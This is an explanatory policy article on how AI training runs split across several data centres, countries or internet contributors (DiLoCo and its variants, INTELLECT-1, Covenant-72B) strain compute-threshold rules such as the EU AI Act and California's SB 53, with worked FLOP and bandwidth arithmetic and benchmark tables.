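# Training one AI model across several sites and countries: what it means for compute thresholds

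## What do compute thresholds count?

A compute threshold is a legal limit, stated as an amount of computation, that determines which AI models or computing facilities a rule covers. The European Union and California both have one. A developer that uses more than the stated amount to train a model takes on extra duties. The idea dates from a time when developers usually trained a large model on tightly connected chips in one data centre. Companies now sometimes train a single model across several data centres, and start-ups have trained smaller ones on chips in different continents. An official in one country may therefore see only part of a training run whose total computation exceeds the limit.

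### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, and a training run sets them. The developer feeds in text cut into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model predicts each next token, and software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A large run does this for trillions of tokens.

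Almost all of the work of training an AI model is multiplication and addition. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers hold decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. Training could also be measured in chip-hours or dollars, but both change with every new generation of chips. The number of operations stays roughly the same regardless of how old the chips are or how many buildings they are spread across.

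(A warning on spelling: FLOPS or FLOP/s usually means operations *per second*, which is a speed. Many documents write "FLOPs" for the total and some mix the two up. Here FLOP is always the total, and speeds are spelled out.)

The usual estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes in training. Producing the guess takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the correction takes about twice as many, or 4, because the software has to pass the error back through the model and also calculate how much to change the parameter.

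For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, the calculation is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

This approximation leaves out the extra work of relating each token to the earlier ones in a long text. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula should include only the parameters in use, which can be far fewer than the number stored.

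An inspector who doesn't know the model's size can calculate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds and the operations each chip actually performs per second. Policy papers often measure hardware in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job might get 40% of that. On those assumptions, 2,000 H100s would need about 87 days for the example above. This method works only if the inspector knows about all of the chips.

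*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training at Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. The first is pretraining, the stage described so far. The second is reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. In this stage the model produces attempts at a task, a scoring process grades them, and the software adjusts the parameters to favour what scored well. Generating the attempts also takes computation, so a compute figure based on the pretraining text alone is too low.

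Measuring only pretraining can miss important differences between models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, scored nearly the same on the standard measure of pretraining but reached 130, 133 and 140 points on the company's internal index of capability. The test settings varied, so the gaps are approximate. Still, a regulator who looked only at pretraining would have seen little difference between the three models.

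### Why regulate arithmetic at all?

People who draft safety rules care about what a model can do and what harm might follow, rather than the amount of computation itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. A developer who has chosen a model size and a data set can work out the pretraining compute before training starts.

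The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws. Researchers found by experiment that a model's prediction errors fall fairly predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds based on this link "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". They identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, such as capability tests and incident monitoring. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, likewise treat compute as a first filter and compare it with alternatives such as direct tests of capability. The filter also places little burden on most of the industry, since only a few companies can afford the largest runs and, according to the 2025 paper, they do them once or twice a year.

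Compute is not a very good proxy for risk, even according to people who support using it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capability is an imperfect guide to risk, because a capable model may be well guarded or have no dangerous uses, and that compute is in turn an imperfect guide to capability. The paper concludes that compute should trigger scrutiny and some precautions, but should not by itself determine whether a model is acceptably safe.

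Recent evidence has weakened the proxy further. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. According to a LessWrong post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning. Strong models can therefore now stay below California's limit, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*Liberty Times*) explains in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). The newspaper also reports that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 to cut the limit for large developers to a tenth of its present level.

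A commenter on the LessWrong post points out, however, that Kaplan's word "most" leaves room for the very strongest Claude models to have used more than 10^26 operations, and guesses that they did. If that is right, the threshold still catches the strongest models but misses a growing number just below them. Lowering it would help catch those models, but it wouldn't settle which operations to count, which is the problem created by splitting a training run.

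### Run thresholds and cluster thresholds

Legal limits on compute come in two forms, and dividing up a job affects them in different ways.

A run threshold limits the total compute used to train one model, wherever the computers stand. These are the main figures:

| Rule | Run threshold | Is the 6 × 10^24 example above it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | No |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | No |
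| Proposed international treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Yes |

These thresholds are successive factors of ten apart, so the treaty's limit is a hundredth of California's. The EU and California attach duties to large models, while the treaty would prevent large training runs. California's threshold comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which also counts the compute the developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

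A cluster threshold applies to the capacity of a set of connected chips, whatever their owner uses them for. It is measured in operations per second or H100-equivalents. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a run threshold of 10^26 operations and a cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The cluster threshold covered machines in a single data centre with fast links between them.

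The two can give opposite answers about the same facility. A huge cluster that forecasts the weather is over a cluster threshold and has no training run at all. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is small by current standards, but if somebody left it training one model for long enough, the total would pass 10^26. (It would take nearly eight years, at the 40% efficiency assumed above, so this isn't a very practical worry.)

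Splitting a large training run among several sites does not formally change how the run threshold applies. A site is one physical location whose chips have fast local links to each other. The run still produces one model, and its training compute is the sum of the compute used at all the sites. But splitting the run makes it harder to find out that total and to establish that someone has the legal power to act on it.

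A cluster threshold counts the chips in one cluster, so splitting them across sites can lower the count. Under a hypothetical limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents, a company with 60,000 at one site would be over. If it had 15,000 at each of four sites, each site would be under. The company could do this openly and legally unless the law treated the four sites as one cluster. An advantage of cluster thresholds is that an inspector can check them by looking at a building, without knowing what the chips are computing. But the drafter has to define which chips count as "connected", and that gets difficult once useful training can run over slow links.

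### Who splits a run, and why

Policy writing often uses "distributed" and "decentralised" as if they meant the same. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue for separating them. Engineers used to call training distributed if it ran on more than one chip, but every leading model now needs a great many chips, so the old meaning no longer distinguishes anything. They propose this instead:

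- **Distributed training** is training one model at several distant sites under one coordinating organisation. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5.
- **Decentralised training** is training one model on computers contributed by many parties, with no single owner of the hardware and little or no central control. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the ordinary internet.

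Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is their example of the older arrangement, with one organisation and one location.

Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training more strictly than the definition above, requiring that there be no central coordinating entity. INTELLECT-1 doesn't really meet that requirement, since a company organised it, and they say that no training system was fully decentralised when they wrote. "Little or no" control fits the real cases better. Under either definition, the difference between distributed and decentralised training matters a lot for enforcement. A regulator can contact the company behind a distributed run, which knows the total compute used. In a fully decentralised run, each contributor might know only its own share, and there may be nobody for the regulator to contact.

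The main reason to split a training run across sites is electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs of 2025 at well over 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much power to one customer, and permits take time, so a company may find it easier to build several smaller data centres and connect them. Google has already trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre, though the distances between them are not public. People who organise decentralised runs want to pool enough hardware to compete with the big companies, and to own the resulting model in common.

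Unlike the practices described above, compute structuring is a form of evasion. It means dividing or altering a computing job in order to stay below a regulatory threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) takes the word from finance, where "structuring" describes splitting up transactions so that none attracts attention. The risk it describes is that a customer could spread one training run over several cloud companies, each of which sees only its own portion. "Altering" covers changes that don't divide the job between places, such as moving work from a stage of training that a rule counts to one that it leaves out.

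The same four data centres, running the same software, could be an ordinary engineering project or an attempt to evade the law, depending on the developer's purpose, which a hardware inventory doesn't show. If a rule applied only to deliberate avoidance, the regulator would have to prove intent. Treating every training run split across sites as suspect would also catch companies that split their runs only because the local grid can't supply enough power.

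Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood of structuring is uncertain, but they think newer training methods, which need far less communication between sites, make it much more feasible than before. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treated structuring as less of a concern. It estimated that a customer would need more than ten cloud companies to get under the threshold, and argued that finding that many with enough capacity would be hard, let alone using them unnoticed. But the number of parts needed depends on how far the run exceeds the threshold. A run at twice the threshold needs only three equal parts for each to fall below it.

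### A run in four countries

The rest of this discussion uses the example of an organisation that trains a single model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, divided equally among four countries (5 × 10^25 FLOP in each).

For example, the model might have about 580 billion parameters and be trained on 58 trillion tokens. Each country's chips would hold a copy of the whole model and train it on a quarter of the text, 14.5 trillion tokens, and the four copies would periodically merge what they had learned. If the run lasted 100 days, each country would host about 14,500 H100s, again assuming 40% efficiency. Real runs will not divide so evenly, but an equal split keeps the arithmetic simple.

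The whole run is twice California's figure and twenty times the EU's, so each quarter is half of California's figure and five times the EU's. If all four countries adopted a limit of 10^26 and applied it only to computing on their own soil, none would regulate any part of the run, even though the whole run is well over the limit. A limit of 10^25 would cover the part in each country. The run would have to be split into more than twenty equal parts for each to fall below the EU's figure, and into more than two hundred for each to fall below the proposed treaty's.

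## How can one model be trained at distant sites?

Developers usually train a large model as many copies, even at a single site. Each copy runs on its own group of chips and trains on different text, and the groups combine their results after every step. Training across distant sites uses the same arrangement, but the copies have to exchange a great deal of data, and long-distance links are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. Low-communication training reduces this problem by having each site train alone for many steps before exchanging updates.

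### The ordinary method

The ordinary method is called data-parallel training. At each step, the developer splits a batch of text, often millions of tokens, among copies of the model. Each copy predicts the tokens in its share and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. The copies average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so they start the next step identical.

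The gradient is as long as the model itself. With 100 billion parameters and 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, one exchange comes to 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If a step lasts 10 seconds, each site has to send 160 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) for the whole run. A developer can lower that figure by exchanging less often, by using fewer bits per number, or both:

| What each site sends | 100 billion parameters | The four-country run (580 billion) |
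|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per value, every step | 160 Gbit/s | 928 Gbit/s |
| 16 bits per value, every 100 steps | 1.6 Gbit/s | 9.3 Gbit/s |
| 4 bits per value, every 100 steps | 0.4 Gbit/s | 2.3 Gbit/s |

These figures assume 10-second steps and two sites. With more sites, a common method is to pass the data around a ring, where each of n sites sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the update. For four countries the factor is 1.5, so the last figure in the table becomes about 3.5 Gbit/s.

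The averages also leave out the time chips spend waiting for data. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model has a link of exactly 1.6 Gbit/s. A hundred steps take 1,000 seconds, and the exchange takes another 1,000. If the chips stop during the exchange, they are idle half the time. Cutting the idle time to 5% would take a link of about 30 Gbit/s, which would be unused most of the time. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from simulations of a 405-billion-parameter model. Keeping its chips busy half the time took about 127 Gbit/s with an exchange at every step, and 2 Gbit/s with one every 100 steps.

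### DiLoCo

Skipping 99 exchanges out of 100 would leave the sites with different models, so they need a way to merge what those models have learned. The best-known method comes from *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper whose title is short for "distributed low-communication". It adapts federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stays where it is, such as on people's phones.

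One round of DiLoCo goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own text for a fixed number of steps, called H. These are the inner steps, and they work like ordinary training.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The result is the site's outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared model. Every site receives the updated model and starts the next round.

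In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ_old − θ_1) + (θ_old − θ_2) + … + (θ_old − θ_M)]

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Here θ_old is the full list of parameters at the start of the round, M is the number of sites, and θ_1 to θ_M are the sites' lists after H inner steps each. Δ is the average outer gradient and θ_new is the merged model. The subtraction looks backwards because optimisers, by convention, move opposite to the gradient.

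For example, a parameter might start the round at 5.00. Four sites train separately and end with 4.60, 4.80, 4.70 and 4.90. These results are 0.40, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10 below the starting value, an average drop of 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from 5.00 gives 4.75, the plain average of the four results.

Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly, so DiLoCo uses an outer optimiser with Nesterov momentum, which takes earlier rounds into account:

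v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

v is a running total of past outer gradients, and μ sets how much of it carries over to the next round (Charles and colleagues use 0.9). The outer learning rate, η, scales the whole step. If the sites push a parameter in the same direction round after round, the total builds up and the parameter moves faster, while pushes in opposite directions mostly cancel. Setting μ to 0 and η to 1 gives the plain average again.

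In their main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on eight groups of chips, which exchanged updates every 500 steps for 128 rounds. They scored it by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data-parallel training with the same amount of computation reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. A third version, which made eight times as many updates one after another, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

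Each group in this test trained on a different kind of text, and the final result was about as good as when the text was mixed at random. The hardware can also differ between groups. As a result, the parts of a run may look different to inspectors in different countries. But each site holds the complete model during the run and has the finished version at the end.

### Sending the update in pieces

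DiLoCo lowers average traffic but still sends the whole update in one burst while the chips wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) dealt with the burst in two ways and also compressed the data.

The researchers divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronised them in turn. If there are two fragments and H is 100, the sites might exchange the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, but the largest single transfer is half the size. Sites also keep training while a fragment is being sent, and merge it when it arrives. By then their own parameters have changed a little, so the update is slightly out of date. The researchers found almost no harm from delays of up to ten steps and recommend staying within five. They also compressed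 the transfers by sending 4 bits per value.

Streaming DiLoCo was tested on a model with a billion parameters, trained as two copies on up to 250 billion tokens. The final prediction error (loss) was 2.45, the same as with data-parallel training. Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes of data, about 400 times less than the 4,418 terabytes exchanged in data-parallel training.

The bandwidth figures for larger models come from a simulation. In it, a model with 100 billion parameters needed a link of between 1 and 5 Gbit/s to keep chips busy 95% of the time, compared with about 300 Gbit/s for data-parallel training. The simulation covers only the links between data centres, not the networks inside them. The requirement was about the same for models of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. A bigger model has a bigger update, but its steps also take longer, which leaves more time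 to send the update. A regulator therefore can't assume that the size of frontier models will keep their training in one place.

Sending while computing seems to depend on the fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper from June 2026, reports an attempt to do this without them on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another.

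Researchers are still refining the timing of exchanges. In *LACCO*, Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (November 2026) describe a method that lets sites keep computing during the whole exchange without using out-of-date updates, by having each site alternate between two versions of the parameters. They tested it on models of up to half a billion parameters and up to 16 copies. *AutoLoCo* (September 2026) adjusts the interval between exchanges during the run. In its main comparison, it needed 73 exchanges where DiLoCo used 100, and ended with a slightly lower loss. Neither method changes much for a regulator, since sites are already easy to connect for a run that needs 2 Gbit/s.

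### Sites that don't wait for each other

In both versions of DiLoCo, the sites still have to stay synchronized, so if one breaks down or runs slowly, the others have to wait for it. Google researchers removed this restriction in April 2026 with Decoupled DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes the method in detail.

The system consists of learners and a central synchroniser. Each learner is a group of chips that continuously trains its own copy of the model. The synchroniser collects one fragment of the model at a time from the learners, merges the versions, and sends the result back. It goes ahead once it has versions from a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, which was one in most of the tests. Learners that have processed more text since the last exchange get more weight in the average. A learner that has been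 absent for a long time catches up by copying the model from a neighbouring learner that is working properly.

Without a further precaution, a quorum of one can make the trained model worse. In a test with chips of different speeds, average scores on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the synchroniser went ahead as soon as one learner was ready. The score recovered to 37.0 when the team had the synchroniser use any spare time to wait briefly for the others.

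Some of the published results come from models that the team really trained, and others from simulation:

| Measure | Data-parallel | Decoupled DiLoCo | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on text tasks, 9 billion parameters | 67.8 | 68.0 | Real training |
| Average score on image tasks, 9 billion parameters | 56.2 | 55.3 | Real training |
| Useful computing time, 1.2 million chips with frequent failures | 58% | 88% | Simulation |
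| Link speed needed between 8 data centres, 5 billion parameters | 198 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s | Simulation |

The scores for models with 2 and 5 billion parameters were also close, though data-parallel training was about two points ahead on image tasks at 5 billion.

For the failure test, the team assumed that each chip breaks down once a year on average, which means that one in a group of 1.2 million fails about every 26 seconds. They had far fewer chips, so they simulated a schedule of failures and applied it to a real training run, leaving out a share of the work whenever a failure was scheduled. The resulting model, which had 5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of text, scored 69.8 on text tasks. The data-parallel model trained under the same schedule scored 69.7. The effect of failures on the model was therefore measured in real training, while the 88% and 58% figures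 depend on assumptions about how chips fail and how quickly they recover.

The 58% figure is for a version of data-parallel training that can drop failed chips and continue with the rest. The chart in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), shows 27% instead, which is a less fair comparison because it is for a version that can't do this.

The team also tested training over real distances, using eight learners in four regions of the United States to train a model with 12 billion parameters over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Douillard says existing internet connections between data centres can roughly provide this bandwidth. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre. Data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten to twenty times slower, although the team admits that the comparison is somewhat contrived, because anyone planning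 data-parallel training would have arranged more bandwidth.

In another experiment, they started a run with four learners and at times raised the number to as many as sixteen, as if borrowing chips that were free at night. The total computation stayed the same, and the run finished in 62% of the usual time with little effect on quality. A regulator who counted the chips on a single day could badly misjudge the size of such a run. The total has to include the computation done at every site for as long as it took part.

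### How much can the updates shrink?

Streaming DiLoCo sends 4 bits per value and Decoupled DiLoCo optionally does the same, but going much lower seems hard. When the Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested a model with 2 billion parameters, moving from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%. Moving to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and moving to 1 bit raised it by 83%, which makes the model useless.

Telecoms engineers design long-distance fibre links to deliver data without errors 99.999% of the time. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, published in November 2026, Reddy examined whether training needs links that reliable. In a simulation with four sites, training needed about 5 bits per value and could miss 2% of the exchanges, but the model was a toy network with 22,000 parameters. Reddy also tried a language model with 70 million parameters, for which one bit per value was enough, but only in the early part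 of training. As Reddy says, it is still unknown how much precision a language model needs late in training.

Reddy's simulated fibre link carries about 158 billion values a second over 1,000 km on one wavelength of light, at 5 bits per value. A complete update for the 580-billion-parameter model in the four-country example would take under four seconds to send at 5 bits per value, or about eleven at 16 bits. A fibre can carry dozens of wavelengths, and with ten of them four sites could exchange full 16-bit gradients round a ring in under two seconds.

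A rich developer may therefore not need DiLoCo. With enough dedicated fibre, it could use ordinary data-parallel training between cities and accept some waiting. *DeMo* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the data-parallel method, but reduces what the copies exchange. It transforms the data so that a few large components carry most of the information, and sends only those. A legal definition of distributed training based on infrequent exchanges or slow links would miss both cases. It's safer to define distributed training by its result, which is one model trained at several sites.

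### What is lost

Splitting a run has a price in quality. If the sites train alone for too long they drift apart, and averaging their results no longer gives what a single tightly connected run would have found. Charles and colleagues made the most careful measurements of this. They trained models of seven sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, each with data-parallel training and with DiLoCo using one, two, four or eight copies. Every model got 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the copies synchronised every 30 steps. They then used the results to choose settings for two larger models. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than that of data-parallel training:

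| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

Training more copies of the model makes the result worse, but the effect is smaller for larger models. With two copies, DiLoCo even overtakes data-parallel training. It also does better with just one, when there are no other copies to exchange updates with, so the outer optimiser seems to help by itself.

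Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a larger difference in compute. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data-parallel results, a loss 0.3% higher corresponds to about 6% less compute, and the 1.1% penalty with eight copies corresponds to about 20% less. If the 6% figure held at much larger scale, the four-country run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would produce roughly the model that 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP would have produced at one site. That difference would matter little to a developer with a strong reason to split the run.

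Whether it holds is uncertain. The paper's fitted curves imply that DiLoCo with four copies should have been slightly ahead at 10 billion parameters, but the actual model was 0.3% behind. The prediction for two copies was correct. The 10-billion-parameter model also took only about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 1/17,000 of the compute in the four-country run. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a November 2026 paper on finding hidden data centres, nobody knows the exact overhead of splitting a run at frontier scale either. Its own estimate, from a simulator, is that the extra compute is trivial unless there are many sites with little memory and slow links.

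The interval between exchanges also matters. Charles and colleagues tried intervals from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronising at every step gave the highest loss, but among the other intervals, longer ones gave a higher loss. This effect was weaker in larger models. In the original 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues lengthened the interval from 50 steps to 1,000, and perplexity rose by 2.9%.

For someone choosing a threshold, the number of copies is probably the most important of these limits. If a run were split into the twenty-odd parts needed to get below the EU's figure, or the two hundred-odd needed for the proposed treaty's, and each part trained its own copy, the run would be far outside the range that Charles and colleagues tested. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team partly explains why many copies are a problem. The outer gradients from different copies are almost at right angles, so they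 partly cancel when averaged. With M copies, the average is only about 1/√M as long as each gradient, which is a half for four copies and about a fourteenth for two hundred. The team corrects for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately, which helped a good deal with sixteen copies.

Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) also address this weakness in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* Their method, IsoLoCo, adapts a technique for combining separately fine-tuned models. It evens out the strength of the update in different directions so that a few don't dominate. IsoLoCo beat DiLoCo by a growing margin as they added copies, up to 128, and closed much of the gap to data-parallel training. Their main comparison used a model with only 178 million parameters, so it provides little evidence about a frontier run split into two hundred pieces. Still, a drafter who sets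 a low threshold on the assumption that nobody could split a run that finely should expect that assumption to become weaker.

### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread

All of this concerns pretraining, where every site changes all of the parameters and the changes have to be merged. Reinforcement learning is easier to split between sites because the model's attempts at a task don't depend on each other. Computers anywhere can generate the attempts, while one central site makes all the updates to the parameters. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes such a system, with a trainer on a well-connected cluster and the generating chips spread over several cloud companies or regions.

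The generating sites send the trainer mostly text and scores, and an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up a few tens of kilobytes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) points out that more data flows the other way, because the generating sites need the new parameters after each update. For a model with 580 billion parameters, a full set is 1.16 terabytes, which would take about two and a half hours to send over a 1 Gbit/s link.

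Each step of reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters only slightly, and the generating sites store them in a rounded 16-bit form. Most adjustments are too small to change the rounded values, so the developer doesn't need to send them. *AuroraRL* puts the share of values that do change at around 1% per step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a live test over the public internet in which sending only the changed values cut traffic more than a hundredfold, with no effect on training. At a hundredth of the size, the update in the example would arrive in about a minute and a half.

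The generating sites can also work with slightly outdated parameters. Prime Intellect's reinforcement-learning run INTELLECT-2 let them lag a few updates behind while new versions spread through relay servers. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) describes the limits of this approach. Some kinds of training need attempts from the current version of the model and tolerate little delay. One is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from another.

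This arrangement makes training compute harder to count. A site that only generates attempts never adjusts the model's parameters, and its chips do much the same work as chips that answer customers' questions. A rule that defined training as adjusting parameters would leave out all of that site's computation, even though the finished model depends on it.

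## How large have such runs been, and how far could they grow?

The largest known run over the ordinary internet produced Covenant-72B, a model that its makers announced in March 2026. It took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU's run threshold. Companies have split much larger runs between their own data centres, but they publish few details, and the buildings were sometimes close together. These are the main cases:

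| Run | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Sites | Links between sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 machines, on different continents | Internet, 0.2 Gbit/s upwards | About as good as its compute would suggest |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Contributors approved by the organiser | Internet | Weak first version |
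| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 contributors at a time, at least 70 in all | Internet, 0.5 Gbit/s down and 0.11 up | Close to a good open model of 2023 |
| Nemotron-4 test (Nvidia, 2025) | 340 billion | Not given | 2, in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia | Speed not given; about 1,000 km | 96% of single-site speed |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | Not public | Not public | Several data centres | Not public | Commercial model |
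| Gemini 2.5 (Google, 2025) | Not public | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | Probably 2 to 4 nearby buildings | Not public | Commercial model |

The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the usual formula, using 1.2 trillion training tokens for Consilience and 1.1 trillion for Covenant-72B. The estimate for Gemini 2.5 is from *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used for AI.

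### Runs over the internet

Prime Intellect wanted to use cheap, idle chips wherever they were, but the connections between them could be as slow as 0.2 Gbit/s, compared with up to 800 Gbit/s between machines in one cluster. Its INTELLECT-1 run used DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 100 steps at 8 bits per value. At its peak, the run used 112 H100 chips across 14 machines. They computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for about 8, so they were computing 82% of the time.

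Covenant AI did better with a model seven times as large. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors computed for 20 minutes at a time and then needed only 70 seconds to communicate, which kept their chips busy 94.5% of the time. The training method, SparseLoCo, is related to DiLoCo and makes each update more than 146 times smaller by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, at 2 bits each.

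In Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, cutting updates to 2 bits per value badly damaged the model. Covenant AI probably avoided this damage at 2 bits because each contributor stores whatever it leaves out of an update and adds it to later ones. So 4 bits per value is not a firm lower limit, and a regulator shouldn't use it to calculate the minimum bandwidth a run could need.

Prime Intellect and Nous Research chose who could take part in their runs. Covenant AI let anyone with the hardware join, and paid contributors in cryptocurrency through a blockchain network called Bittensor. A program called a validator tested the contributors' updates on small samples of text and selected which updates to merge. It also checked whether each update helped more on the contributor's assigned text than on other text, which made it harder to get paid for copying someone else's work.

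The contributors owned data-centre equipment and expected to be paid. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would cost something like $330,000 at the price Epoch AI gives for a full rack. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on a blockchain company's blog, describes them as anonymous people on home internet connections, but at most their connections were like those in homes.

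The run also used few chips. On average, the validator accepted updates from 16.9 contributors per round. With eight chips each, they had about 135 chips, which processed 200 million tokens in a 21-minute round. At that pace, 1.1 trillion tokens take about 81 days. The run actually took longer, since Templar's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, dates the launch to 12 September 2025.

Covenant-72B still seems to be the largest run of its kind. Its former network planned a trillion-parameter model for May 2026, but what came out that summer was much smaller. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition in which separate participants took turns improving a 10-billion-parameter model. Each challenger started from the current best version and replaced it only if it predicted text measurably better, which happened in 203 of 2,163 contests. A follow-up model has 110 billion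 parameters, about 7.3 billion of which are used for each token. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* reports that the published starting version had only random weights and had not yet been pretrained.

A compute threshold for single training runs is hard to apply to the competition, because the final model contains the work of many people who trained it in turn, not at several sites at once. A regulator would have to add up the compute they each used and decide whether to count the failed challengers' compute as well.

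Two other projects have larger parameter counts but don't change this assessment. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration in which four computers on the internet trained a model with 176 billion parameters. It tested whether the software works, and the post gives no compute figure. The other project, DiLoCoX, trained a model with 107 billion parameters, but 0G, a company that promotes the method, acknowledges that the slow internet link was simulated.

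Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a method that differs more from DiLoCo, in which the start-up Pluralis Research divides the model itself so that each computer holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Pluralis has trained models of about 8 billion parameters this way, one of them through a network of volunteers. An inspector who seized one site's computers would get only a fragment of the model, rather than the complete copy that a DiLoCo site holds.

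### How good were the models?

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on Covenant-72B, the two earlier internet-trained models, and two models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters (K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B). The tests included MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and on which guessing would score about 25%. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

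| Model | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% | 70.3% | 44.8% |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% | 63.7% | 31.1% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% | 80.6% | 56.8% |
| K2 (one cluster) | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% | 82.9% | 53.8% |
| LLaMA-2-70B (one cluster) | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% | 84.3% | 57.4% |

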